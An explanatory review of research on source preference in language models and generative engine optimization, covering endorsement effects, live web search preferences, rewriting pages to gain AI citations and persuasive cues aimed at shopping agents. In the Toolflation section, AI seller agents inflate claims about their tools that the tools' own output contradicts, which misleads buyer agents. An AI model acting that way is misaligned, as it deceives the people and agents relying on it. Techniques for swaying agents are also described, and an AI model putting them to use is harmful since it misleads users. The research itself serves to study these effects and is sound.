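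| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

(All figures are in points, and both preference columns are for inputs without repetition.)

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79% and about 72.5% of the original preference remained. In the second, the preference for government sources grew, possibly because of the added prompt, so the method did more than preserve the original ranking. It is unclear whether the method would work on larger models or on ordinary web pages, which rarely repeat each other word for word.

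### How much does an endorser's expertise matter?

A source can also endorse a claim in a text it didn't write. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested the effect of such endorsements by adding one line, such as "A Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B", to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. The line gave no reasons, and the endorser's expertise varied across four levels. The 11 models tested were all open, had at most 32 billion parameters, and included Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 3.1 32B.

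Models were generally more likely to follow an endorsement when the endorser had more expertise, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. The clearest case was an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of the MedQA medical questions correctly with no endorsement. Its accuracy rose by 38.1 percentage points when a physician endorsed the correct answer and fell by 35.6 when a physician endorsed a wrong one. It fell by only 1.9 when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer. The model also became more confident in its answers when a physician endorsed a wrong answer.

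Mammen and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability, but on these figures following the physician could still be a good policy. If the physician is right with probability *p*, the expected change in accuracy is

0.381*p* − 0.356(1 − *p*),

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 0.48. A physician who is right 90% of the time would raise the model's accuracy by about 31 points. This assumes that the size of the effect doesn't depend on which questions the physician gets wrong. The danger is that the line costs nothing to write, and a model that sees only the text cannot tell whether a physician wrote it.

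The researchers also reduced the effect by changing the models' internal activations. They had correct answers written in the style of an expert and of a novice, without labels saying who wrote them, and averaged the difference in activations between the two styles. When a physician had endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting this difference while a model ran moved its accuracy back towards its level without an endorsement. The adjustment was derived from wording alone but weakened the effect of a job title, which suggests that these models partly represent sounding like an expert and being labelled as one in the same way, although the two are very different as evidence. The published comparison covers only wrong endorsements, and the same adjustment might also remove the benefit of correct ones.

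### Source preference in live web searches

In the experiments described so far, researchers prepared the texts and labels that models saw. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the web themselves for products, hotels and research papers. Several of the models were released in 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each of 4,822 requests, the model wrote a query, received up to ten results, each with a title, snippet and address, and chose as many as it judged suitable.

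A site could win more often because it has better items. Song and colleagues therefore had another model check which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the address or site name. They compared only results from the same search that met exactly the same requirements. They also reran each search with the results rotated through every position, so they could compare two items at the same position.

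A site may also look popular because it mostly competed with unpopular ones. To correct for this, the researchers estimated a strength *w* for each site, with 1 for the average site. Against an item from the average site, the site's item is the only one selected with a probability proportional to *w*, and the average site's item with a probability proportional to 1. The probability of a tie, where the model selects both or neither, is proportional to ν√*w*, and ν reflects how common ties are. The preference score is the difference between the first two probabilities:

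τ = (*w* − 1) / (*w* + 1 + ν√*w*).

If *w* is 1.44 and ν is 2, the score is 0.44/4.84, or about 0.09, which means the model selects this site's items about 9 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from the average site.

| Site | Type of search | Lowest and highest score among the 12 models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 to +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 to +27 |
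| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 to +21 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 to −3 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 to −19 |
| arXiv | Papers | +16 to +34 |
| Medium | Papers | −26 to −5 |

Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models mostly agreed on which. Among the four most common sites in each type of search, Amazon and eBay were the only ones that some models significantly favoured and another significantly avoided. Within the Llama and Qwen families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

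### When the less suitable item wins

Song and colleagues also compared pairs in which one item met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted only cases where the model selected exactly one item. When the less suitable item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the median model selected the less suitable item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When neither site was favoured or disfavoured, it did so 19% of the time.

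The 68% probably overstates the harm to users. Among the 20 sites that appeared most often in product searches, the ones that most models disfavoured were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop. Someone who wants to buy a kettle may be better served by a Walmart listing that omits the capacity than by a Reddit thread that mentions it. A person looking for research papers has a reason to prefer arXiv, which hosts papers, to Medium, which hosts blog posts. The list of requirements doesn't capture these differences between sites. But such differences cannot explain why half the models avoided Expedia while ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, since both sites sell hotel rooms.

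Hiding addresses and site names weakened preferences for some sites over others in all 11 models tested. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of disfavoured sites by 5.9. In nine of the models, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

The researchers then took pairs of equally suitable items, swapped their addresses and left everything else unchanged. Every model chose the same item more often under the favoured address. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers. Llama 4 Maverick showed the largest difference, choosing a product 82% of the time under a favoured address and 18% under a disfavoured one. Three of the 12 hotel results could be due to chance, including one based on only 15 pairs.

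### How training creates or removes the preference

A model could learn such a preference if one site's items were usually better in its training data. To test this, Song and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B) to choose the more suitable of two products. They labelled the products with the names of invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and varied how often the better product came from Kelto. They then tested the models on pairs of equally suitable products.

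When the target shop had supplied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models chose that shop's product in 70% to 75% of the test pairs. When it had supplied the better product in 20%, they chose its product in 25% to 29%. With an even split, they chose its product about half the time. Training had rewarded the models only for picking the better product.

The same method changed existing preferences. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs of equally suitable products. That fell to 50% to 52% after training in which each shop had the better product equally often, and to 18% to 25% after training in which Amazon usually had the worse product. To balance the data, the developer has to know in advance which sites to balance. Since the products in each test pair were equally suitable, the results don't show whether the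 models became better at finding the more suitable product.

### When the price is missing

Models sometimes used a shop's reputation to fill in missing information. In one case, the user wanted a shirt set for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The model chose Walmart's over eBay's because of "typical Walmart pricing". Song and colleagues tried three remedies on five models, using pairs of products that met the same requirements. In the first, they added the same acceptable price to both products. In the second, they stated in the prompt that the web address was unrelated to the price, and in the third, that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap.

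| Model | Favoured shop chosen, no remedy | Same price shown | Told address is unrelated to price | Told other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Showing the price helped most with Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1. The general instruction had almost no effect, much like the request not to favour any news outlet. Describing the disfavoured shop as cheap worked on every model, but this requires knowing which shop that is, and it only replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

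### Justified reliance and its limits

The sites that models favoured tended to have better items. Among the 20 most common sites in each type of search, the correlation between a site's preference score and the average share of requirements its items met was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. The preference is therefore often a useful guide to quality, although these correlations don't show that the models learned it from such a pattern.

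When a page leaves something out, it is reasonable to rely on the source's record. Suppose 80% of one shop's kettles cost less than the user's limit, compared with 50% of another's. If neither listing shows a price, choosing the first shop is reasonable. Once both listings show an acceptable price, the shops' records on price no longer matter, and any remaining preference needs another reason, such as easier returns or fewer counterfeits. Qwen3.5 27B still chose the favoured shop 94% of the time after seeing equal prices, which could reflect such a reason or a habit carried over from training.

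Relying on a source's name is an error when the other item is better for the user and the source's record doesn't make up for the difference. For example, a model makes this error if its user asks for a kettle with automatic switch-off and it picks one without that feature, when an equally dependable shop sells one that has it. The agents in the live searches had limited ways to avoid this error because they could not open any page and had to decide from a title, a snippet and a web address.

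## What do publishers and sellers gain by rewriting their text?

A small shop can rewrite its own pages faster than it can build a reputation like Walmart's. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means changing web content so that AI search engines use or cite it more. Tests that change the wording but keep the content fixed show whether wording can sway a model. A publisher also needs to know how large the gain is and whether it lasts once rivals rewrite their pages too.

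### The first GEO experiment

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries, each with the text of the top five Google results, and tested on 1,000 of them. For each test query, they had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random. GPT-3.5 then answered the query from the five pages, with citations.

One study compared nine ways of rewriting text. Four added quotations, citations, statistics or keywords from the query. The other five made the text more fluent, simpler, more technical, more authoritative or richer in unusual words.

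An AI answer does not list its sources in ranked order as a search engine does, so the researchers measured how much of the answer cites a page and how early:

visibility = Σ (words in *s* × e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*)) / (words in the whole answer).

The sum covers every sentence *s* that cites the page, pos(*s*) is the sentence's position in the answer, and *n* is the number of sentences. Pages cited in the same sentence share its words equally. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% across all pages in an answer.

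Suppose an answer about kettles has two 20-word sentences, the first citing a review site and the second a shop. By word count alone, each page would have a 50% share. The position weights are e^(−1/2) = 0.61 and e^(−1) = 0.37, so after scaling to total 100%, the review site has 62% and the shop 38%.

Without rewriting, the chosen page had an average visibility of 19.3%, close to the 20% expected for one page in five. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. The paper's abstract reports this as "up to 40%".

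GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same nine methods with two newer models writing the answers. The table shows the relative change in visibility.

| What the rewrite does | GPT-3.5 (2023 test) | gpt-oss-120b (2026 test) | Llama 3.3 70B (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds quotations | +41% | +10% | +12% |
| Adds statistics | +31% | +15% | +11% |
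| Improves fluency | +28% | +9% | +6% |
| Adds citations | +27% | +8% | +6% |
| Adds technical terms | +18% | +7% | −3% |
| Simplifies the language | +14% | +10% | +6% |
| Sounds more authoritative | +10% | +5% | +4% |
| Uses unusual words | +6% | +1% | −3% |
| Adds keywords from the query | −8% | +2% | +7% |

Quotations and statistics still help, but far less than in 2023. The newer models may be less influenced by them, or the newer rewrites may have contained fewer fabrications. Sourirajan and colleagues told their rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or unverifiable numbers. In one example from the 2023 paper, the rewrite of an article about robots at work made a new claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", a figure that the original passage did not contain, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues nonetheless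 describe their examples as adding no substantial new information.

The experiment's main limit is that the researchers fixed the five sources in advance. The model that wrote the answer received every page, so a rewrite could not affect whether the search system returned a page. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) notes that several later benchmarks also compare rewrites within preselected sets. On the open web, a shop that changes "boils fast" to "boils quickly" might make the model more likely to use its page but lose a match in a word-based search for "fast".

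### A broader test finds little effect

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of its six subject areas involved recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and the other three involved answering questions (from the web, the news and debates). GPT-4o mini did the rewriting, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each wrote answers.

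Most of the methods came from Aggarwal and colleagues. One new method was a rewrite that combined the older ones, and the other put a short summary at the top of the page to guide the model. The paper's stated total is nine methods, but its results list ten.

Instead of counting words, the researchers recorded the order in which an answer cited its sources:

gain = rank before rewriting − rank after rewriting.

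A page that moves from fourth to second place gains 2. The table shows average gains for some of the methods, and the effect of putting the unchanged page first in the model's input.

| Change | GPT-4o mini, retail | GPT-4o mini, web questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku, retail | Claude 3.5 Haiku, web questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | −0.07 | −0.53 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| Citations | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
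| Quotations | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Authoritative tone | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| Older methods combined | +0.18 | +0.02 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Summary at the top | +0.36 | +0.10 | −0.32 | +0.02 |
| Placed first, text unchanged | +2.77 | +0.87 | +1.61 | +0.35 |

With GPT-4o mini, only three of the paper's 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain: the summary for retail goods, the summary for video games, and the combined rewrite for retail goods. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no combination produced a significant gain, and every method lowered the average rank of retail products. The significance test was only for gains, so it does not show which of these losses are larger than chance would produce.

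Although the average effect was near zero, many products changed rank. The summary moved 26.2% of retail products up, moved 12.8% down and left 61.0% at the same rank. A seller who rewrites a single page could therefore see a clear change in either direction, but would learn little about the method from that one result.

Putting a page first in the model's input helped far more than any rewrite. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary search engine optimization, which tries to raise a page's search rank, remains more valuable than rewriting the page for the model. This follows if the AI search engine passes pages to the model in order of search rank. If the engine shuffled them, a higher rank would no longer give a page this advantage.

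Puerto and colleagues attribute the sharp disagreement between the two studies to their different measures. If an answer still cites a kettle page second but now gives it three sentences instead of one, the page gains visibility by word count but keeps the same rank. This plausibly explains part of the disagreement. Puerto and colleagues also argue that the two sets of results agree because the scores in the 2023 paper generally drop once position counts. This is unconvincing, because weighting by position lowered the score for quotations only from 27.8 to 27.2, still far above the 19.3 for unchanged pages. The studies also used different models and rewriting prompts, and either could have contributed.

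### When rivals rewrite too

Suppose an answer draws on ten pages about kettles, and each gets 10% of the reader's attention. One shop rewrites its page and rises to 14%. The other nine now share 86%, or about 9.6% each. If those nine are then rewritten and gain as much as the first, each of the ten pages is back at 10%.

A simple model fills in the stages between. Give every original page a weight of 1 and every rewritten page a weight of *w*, and let attention follow the weights. The first shop's 14% means that *w*/(*w* + 9) = 0.14, so *w* is about 1.47. Once *k* pages have been through a rewrite, each of them receives

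*w* / (*kw* + 10 − *k*).

| Pages that have rewritten | Share of each rewritten page | Share of each other page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 8.1% |
| 9 | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

The last shop to rewrite gains about 3 points, nearly as much as the 4 that the first one gained, but this only returns it to its original share. Every shop has a reason to rewrite at every stage, even though all ten end up where they started and have paid for the work. In the model, total attention is fixed. If the new pages were more informative and drew more people to the search engine, all ten shops could gain readers.

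When Puerto and colleagues increased the number of adopters from one to ten, the average gain per adopter from their two best methods shrank steadily towards zero for retail goods and video games, as expected. The average ends at zero partly as a matter of arithmetic, because one page can move up in a ranking only if another moves down. The decline before that point is more informative because it suggests that early adopters have an advantage and lose it gradually.

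Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. Adding citations to every page cut the visibility of Google's top result by 30.3% and raised that of the fifth result by 115.1%. They present this as good news for small sites, which rarely rank first. The result suggests that a model reading the text gives less weight to the factors that ranked the first page on top. But the percentages overstate the benefit, because a page with little visibility can double it by gaining a few points. Averaging them can even show a gain when average visibility hasn't changed. If a page goes from 5% to 10% on one query and from 10% to 5% on another, its average change is +25%.

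Tests that change only one page therefore cannot predict what happens once a method is popular. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, recommends testing each method with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pages rewritten, and also measuring the effect on the pages left unchanged.

Sourirajan and colleagues rewrote up to all four of a page's rivals, using a mix of older methods. Averaged over all levels of competition, the visibility of an unrewritten page fell from 20.0% to 18.0% with gpt-oss-120b. When all four rivals had been rewritten, even a page rewritten with a single method was less visible than an unrewritten page without competition.

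### Choosing a rewrite after reading the competition

Sourirajan and colleagues then built a system that chooses how to rewrite a page based on the rival pages. They started from 15 methods, each of which can be on or off, giving 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. For each page in the training data, a search procedure tried up to 50 combinations and recorded the resulting visibility. They used these records to train a small model that takes the query and all five pages as input and recommends a combination.

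When rival pages were not rewritten, the new system raised the target page's visibility from 20.0% to 32.6% on gpt-oss-120b and from 20.2% to 29.6% on Llama 3.3 70B. The best earlier system, AgenticGEO, reached 28.0% and 26.8% on the same models. On gpt-oss-120b, the page's visibility under the new system fell by 11.4% as the number of rewritten rivals rose from zero to four, a smaller decline than with any other method.

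So rewriting can still produce a large gain on newer models when the method is chosen to suit the competing pages. But only the target page used the new system, while the competing pages used older ones. If all five pages used it, their shares of visibility would still add up to 100%, so any one page's advantage would probably shrink.

The gain came with a drop in faithfulness to the original page, as scored by another model. The score fell from 8.29 without rewriting to 4.90 with the new system, compared with 7.99 for rewriting for conciseness. The researchers note that the measure penalises any departure from the source, so a true and useful addition lowers the score just as an invention does. Their instructions forbade inventions, but without checking the added facts, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from inventions.

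### Finding out why a page was not cited

A general instruction such as "add statistics" does little for a page that goes uncited for some other reason. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 949 pages that a model had not cited with pages it had cited for the same query. A language model assigned each failure to the first stage at which the page fell short.

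| Why the page was not cited | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The system could not read the page properly | 23.6% |
| The page lacked information that the query asked for | 65.5% |
| The page had the information but presented it badly | 5.4% |
| Something outside the page, such as a limit on text length or a more authoritative rival | 5.5% |

When three graduate students labelled 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the model 84% of the time. Assigning each page to the earliest stage may undercount presentation problems, since a page that lacks the answer can also be badly written. Even so, these figures suggest that missing information matters much more than style. For example, a well-written page about British tax deadlines will not answer a question about American ones.

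Tian and colleagues built AgentGEO, a system that diagnoses why an engine did not cite a page, makes a small repair, checks whether the engine now cites the page and tries again if it does not. It repairs damaged page code, moves important passages and adds missing details. For each of 204 web pages, they used 20 queries to choose the edits and another 40 to measure the result. Using separate sets of queries guards against tailoring a page to the exact wording of one question.

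When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, AgentGEO raised the share of queries for which the engine cited the page from 56.6% to 79.5%. The best of the general methods, simplifying the language, raised it to 71.1%, while adding statistics or citations raised it to 60.5% and an authoritative tone to 59.1%. AgentGEO changed about 5% of each page on average, compared with 25% for the other methods. In a smaller test on 50 pages, it raised the citation rate from 77.0% to 84.7% with GPT-4.1 and from 42.4% to 54.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

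In these tests, the target page was always among the sources. Tian and colleagues also ran a version that included the page only if BM25, the word-matching search method, ranked it in the top ten against 50 competing documents. The results were as follows.

| | Original page | Repaired page |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns the page | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| Model cites the page, if returned | 85.2% | 89.4% |
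| Model cites the page, overall | 43.6% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement came from retrieval. If the repairs had changed only whether the search returned the page, the overall rate would have been about 0.674 × 0.852 = 57%. This fits the finding by Puerto and colleagues that a page's place in the model's input matters more than its style. It also suggests that tests with a fixed set of sources can miss the largest benefit of adding relevant information. The rivals in this test made no repairs, so the gain would probably be smaller in a market where competitors also make them.

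Some pages still went uncited after every attempted repair. For the query "best online machine learning courses", the system added prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's course page, but the model still cited Coursera, a large course platform. Tian and colleagues suspect that reputation decided the outcome. Coursera may also be a better answer for someone comparing many courses, so this case alone does not show an unfair preference.

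### What a sentence is worth to a shopping agent

When an AI agent chooses between products, a sentence that makes it favour one of them works like a discount, because the seller can charge more without losing the sale. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the size of this discount.

They showed models two products with matching ratings and specifications and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. The sentence's *price-equivalent* is the smallest premium *g* at which the model picks the product no more than half the time:

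price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which P(product chosen at premium *g*) ≤ 1/2.

If a model picks the kettle with the added sentence 60% of the time when it costs 12% more than the other kettle, and 30% of the time when it costs 18% more, a straight line between those two points crosses 50% at a premium of 14%. The order of the products and the choice of which one got the sentence were both balanced, so neither could produce the effect on its own.

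The fullest results are for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| Added sentence | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| A neutral factual sentence | 2.0% |

If a claim is worth 12.9% of the price, a seller who adds it to the description of a $50 kettle could charge about $56.45 before the agent switched to an identical kettle at $50.

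At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the neutral sentence almost every time, as it did with the claim about 10,000 customers. A test that only counts choices would make the two sentences look equally persuasive, although one is worth six times as much. In other experiments on style, a preference that decides nearly every choice between identical products may likewise disappear as soon as one is slightly cheaper.

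Some of the models' responses make sense. A recommendation from relevant experts was worth 21.6%, but one from "audio experts" was worth 1.9% when the researchers moved it to a coffee machine. A claim about sales or experts is some evidence of quality if it is true. The researchers assumed, without checking, that each claim was true of its product.

The clearest sign of an error comes from a test that gave the same information in two wordings. One product card said that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, and the other said that one out of ten returns it. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price for the product with the first wording. Other models gave very different results.

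| Model | Claim of 10,000 customers | Expert recommendation | "Keep it" instead of "returns it" | Chose the dearer of two identical products at +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | Over 110% | 1.9% | Over 110% | 44% |

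The last column helps to interpret the others. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time, so its very large price-equivalents mostly show that price has little effect on its choices. Claude Sonnet's value for the expert recommendation is low for the opposite reason. It favored products with the recommendation when prices were equal, but any price difference strongly affected its choices.

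A seller can use the same method to choose what to write. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine claims using five pairs of headphones, then retested the best one, which was worth 13.3 points more than the average of the nine. Rewording a full description while keeping its facts and claims had less effect. Twelve versions of one description had price-equivalents between 2.3% and 8.0%.

The exact values are uncertain because each product category had only six pairs, and rephrasing the shopping request changed some of the larger values by up to 8 points. Newer shopping agents may also respond differently, since GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Nova Micro date from 2024.

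### Sellers' agents that inflate their claims

In the studies so far, researchers chose what the rewrites should contain. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents acting for the sellers decide what to write. The agents were selling real online tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Ten tools competed on each platform to answer 360 questions, such as what bestseller rank a particular product had. Before the competition began, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions.

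Each seller agent saw an example of its own tool's output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. Its one-sentence instruction was to get its tool selected more often, with the option to replace or keep the description. The instruction did not mention honesty or exaggeration. Sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of 19 rounds, using at most 300 characters.

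The sellers ran on five recent models, with all ten sellers in a market using the same one: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.8 Flash. The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only the descriptions.

Under every seller model, the rewritten descriptions claimed more types of data than the vendors' originals. The researchers counted a claim as excessive if the tool returned that type of data for fewer than half of the products or accounts. On Amazon, the average number of excessive claims per description rose from 0.4 to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the seller models, and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Instagram, it rose from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 1.0 under the same four, and to 4.4 under Gemini.

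Each seller saw only one example of its tool's output, so an excessive claim could be an honest mistake. The researchers therefore also counted claims that the example contradicted. By the final round, Gemini sellers' descriptions averaged 4.7 such claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while the other models' descriptions averaged at most 0.8. One tool, a database of seller contacts, could not answer any of the Amazon questions, but it won customers in the rounds when its description presented it as a product data tool.

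The new descriptions also changed which tools the buyers chose. The table shows the share of their choices that went to the tool able to answer the most questions.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
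| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

These figures are averages over the two buyers, whose choices sometimes differed. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller on Amazon, the best tool received 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

Under the first four seller models, the rate at which buyers got their answers never ended more than seven points below its starting level, and it ended higher in 11 of the 16 markets. The best tool lost customers to other tools that could also do the job. Many of the added claims were true, and a description that lists what a tool returns helps a buyer pick the right one.

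Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until all the tools sounded alike. Buyers then chose the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time. Their success rate on Amazon fell from about 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would have got by picking at random. On Instagram, it fell from an average of 77% to 40%. Tools that could answer almost none of the questions received a quarter to two fifths of them.

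The design made this collapse easier. The buyers saw no ratings, names or prices, began each question with no memory of earlier failures, and could not try a second tool. Real marketplaces offer at least some of these protections. The design is a weaker explanation for the difference between seller models, because all of them had the same instruction and incentive. However, in a shorter run on Amazon, adding a sentence to the instruction that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made the inflation under Gemini mild.

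### Useful information or only the look of it

Adding true, relevant facts to a product description can benefit both the seller and the buyer. For example, "Boils a litre in 3 minutes 40 seconds" helps someone choose between kettles, if someone measured it. A rewrite that only appears to add such facts benefits the seller but harms the buyer. "Engineered for outstanding thermal performance" sounds technical but gives the buyer nothing to compare. An invented boiling time is harder to spot because it looks like useful information.

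Of the experiments above, *Toolflation* best separates presentation from information. Because the researchers ran the tools, they could check each claim against what the tool returned and measure whether buyers ended up better off. *A Cue's Hidden Price* separates the two only in part. Its comparison between "keep it" and "returns it" isolates presentation, but a claim of 10,000 customers also adds information, and nobody checked whether it was true.

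The studies of web pages are weaker on this point. Aggarwal and colleagues and Puerto and colleagues measured whether a page gained from rewriting, but did not check the added quotations and statistics. Tian and colleagues measured how similar the repaired page was to the original, but a page that is 95% unchanged can still contain a new falsehood. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* instructs the seller's model not to invent product features, which is a start but does not show that the model obeyed.

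*VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), which studies AI answers about elections, distinguishes rewrites that change only structure or style from those that add evidence. This shows whether a gain needs new material, but not whether the material is true. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) has a stricter rule for one set of its rewrites, which may highlight statistics and quotations already on the page but may not add, remove or alter any fact. If such a rewrite gains visibility, new information cannot be the reason. To measure how much useful information increases visibility, a researcher would also need a version with new, verified facts.

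Pages often lack such facts, if the diagnosis by Tian and colleagues is right. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a method that looks for gaps in what a page covers and inserts short additions at the relevant places, leaving the rest of the text mostly unchanged. A kettle seller could use it to discover that buyers want to know the noise level, but would still have to measure it.

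Whether sellers make that effort depends on what the search engine rewards. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulated an engine that rewards facts supported by a source and penalises signs of manipulation. In response, the simulated writers rewrote their text more substantially and the engine's answers improved, but the writers' overall exposure stayed about the same.

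## Do these tactics work on deployed AI search engines?

Most of the rewriting tests gave the model a fixed set of pages, but a deployed engine finds its own, and outsiders usually see only the answer and its links. Researchers who study deployed engines therefore mostly collect many answers and look for what the cited pages have in common. These studies are closer to real use than laboratory tests, but they provide weaker evidence of what causes a citation.

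In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent a set of questions every day for 90 days to GPT-5.4 nano (for ChatGPT), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar, all with web search on. The set had 651 questions about home internet in the United States, where a few large brands dominate, and 55 about software that building and engineering firms use to prepare proposals, where most vendors are small. They collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. On home internet, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

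### Why FAQ blocks seem to work

Advisers on AI visibility often tell publishers to add a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to each page. In the home internet data, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. But when Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, those with an FAQ block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

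A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A famous shop has 100 pages about kettles, each cited 20 times, and 50 have an FAQ block. A small shop also has 100 pages, each cited twice, and 20 have an FAQ block. Within each shop, the block makes no difference to citations. Yet across both shops, pages with the block average 14.9 citations and pages without it average 8.9, because most pages with the block belong to the famous shop.

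The real data have the same pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, in which a difference in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter.

To remove the effect of the website, Chen and Koudas fitted the equation

log₂(1 + c) = α + βx + other features + error,

where *c* is the number of times the engines cited a page over the 90 days and *x* is 1 if the page has an FAQ block and 0 otherwise. Each website has its own α, which absorbs everything that its pages share, such as its fame. The percentage effect is 100 × (2^β − 1), so a β of −0.05 corresponds to the 3.4% drop.

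The other practices that advisers recommend lost their apparent benefit in the same way.

| Practice | Difference across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup (labels in the code that describe the page to machines) | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading, by one standard deviation | +11.7% | −1.1% |

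Every difference across websites was statistically significant, but none of the differences within a website were. The data cannot rule out small benefits from these practices, since even a 6.9% gain for summary boxes was not significant. The comparison also covers only pages with at least two citations, so it would miss a practice that helped an uncited page get its first citation.

Chen and Koudas tested 14 page features, but none of them counts statistics or quotations, or measures how confident a text sounds. The closest feature to adding citations, the number of other sites a page links to, had no clear effect. Their results therefore count against the usual advice about page layout and author boxes, but the study did not test the methods that produced gains in fixed sets of pages.

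### Matching the question

Chen and Koudas called an effect real only if it passed five tests. It had to remain significant after a correction for testing many features, keep being selected when they resampled the data, and still appear after a machine-learning adjustment for the other variables. Its shape had to be plausible, without repeated ups and downs, and its direction had to be the same in at least four of five versions of the analysis.

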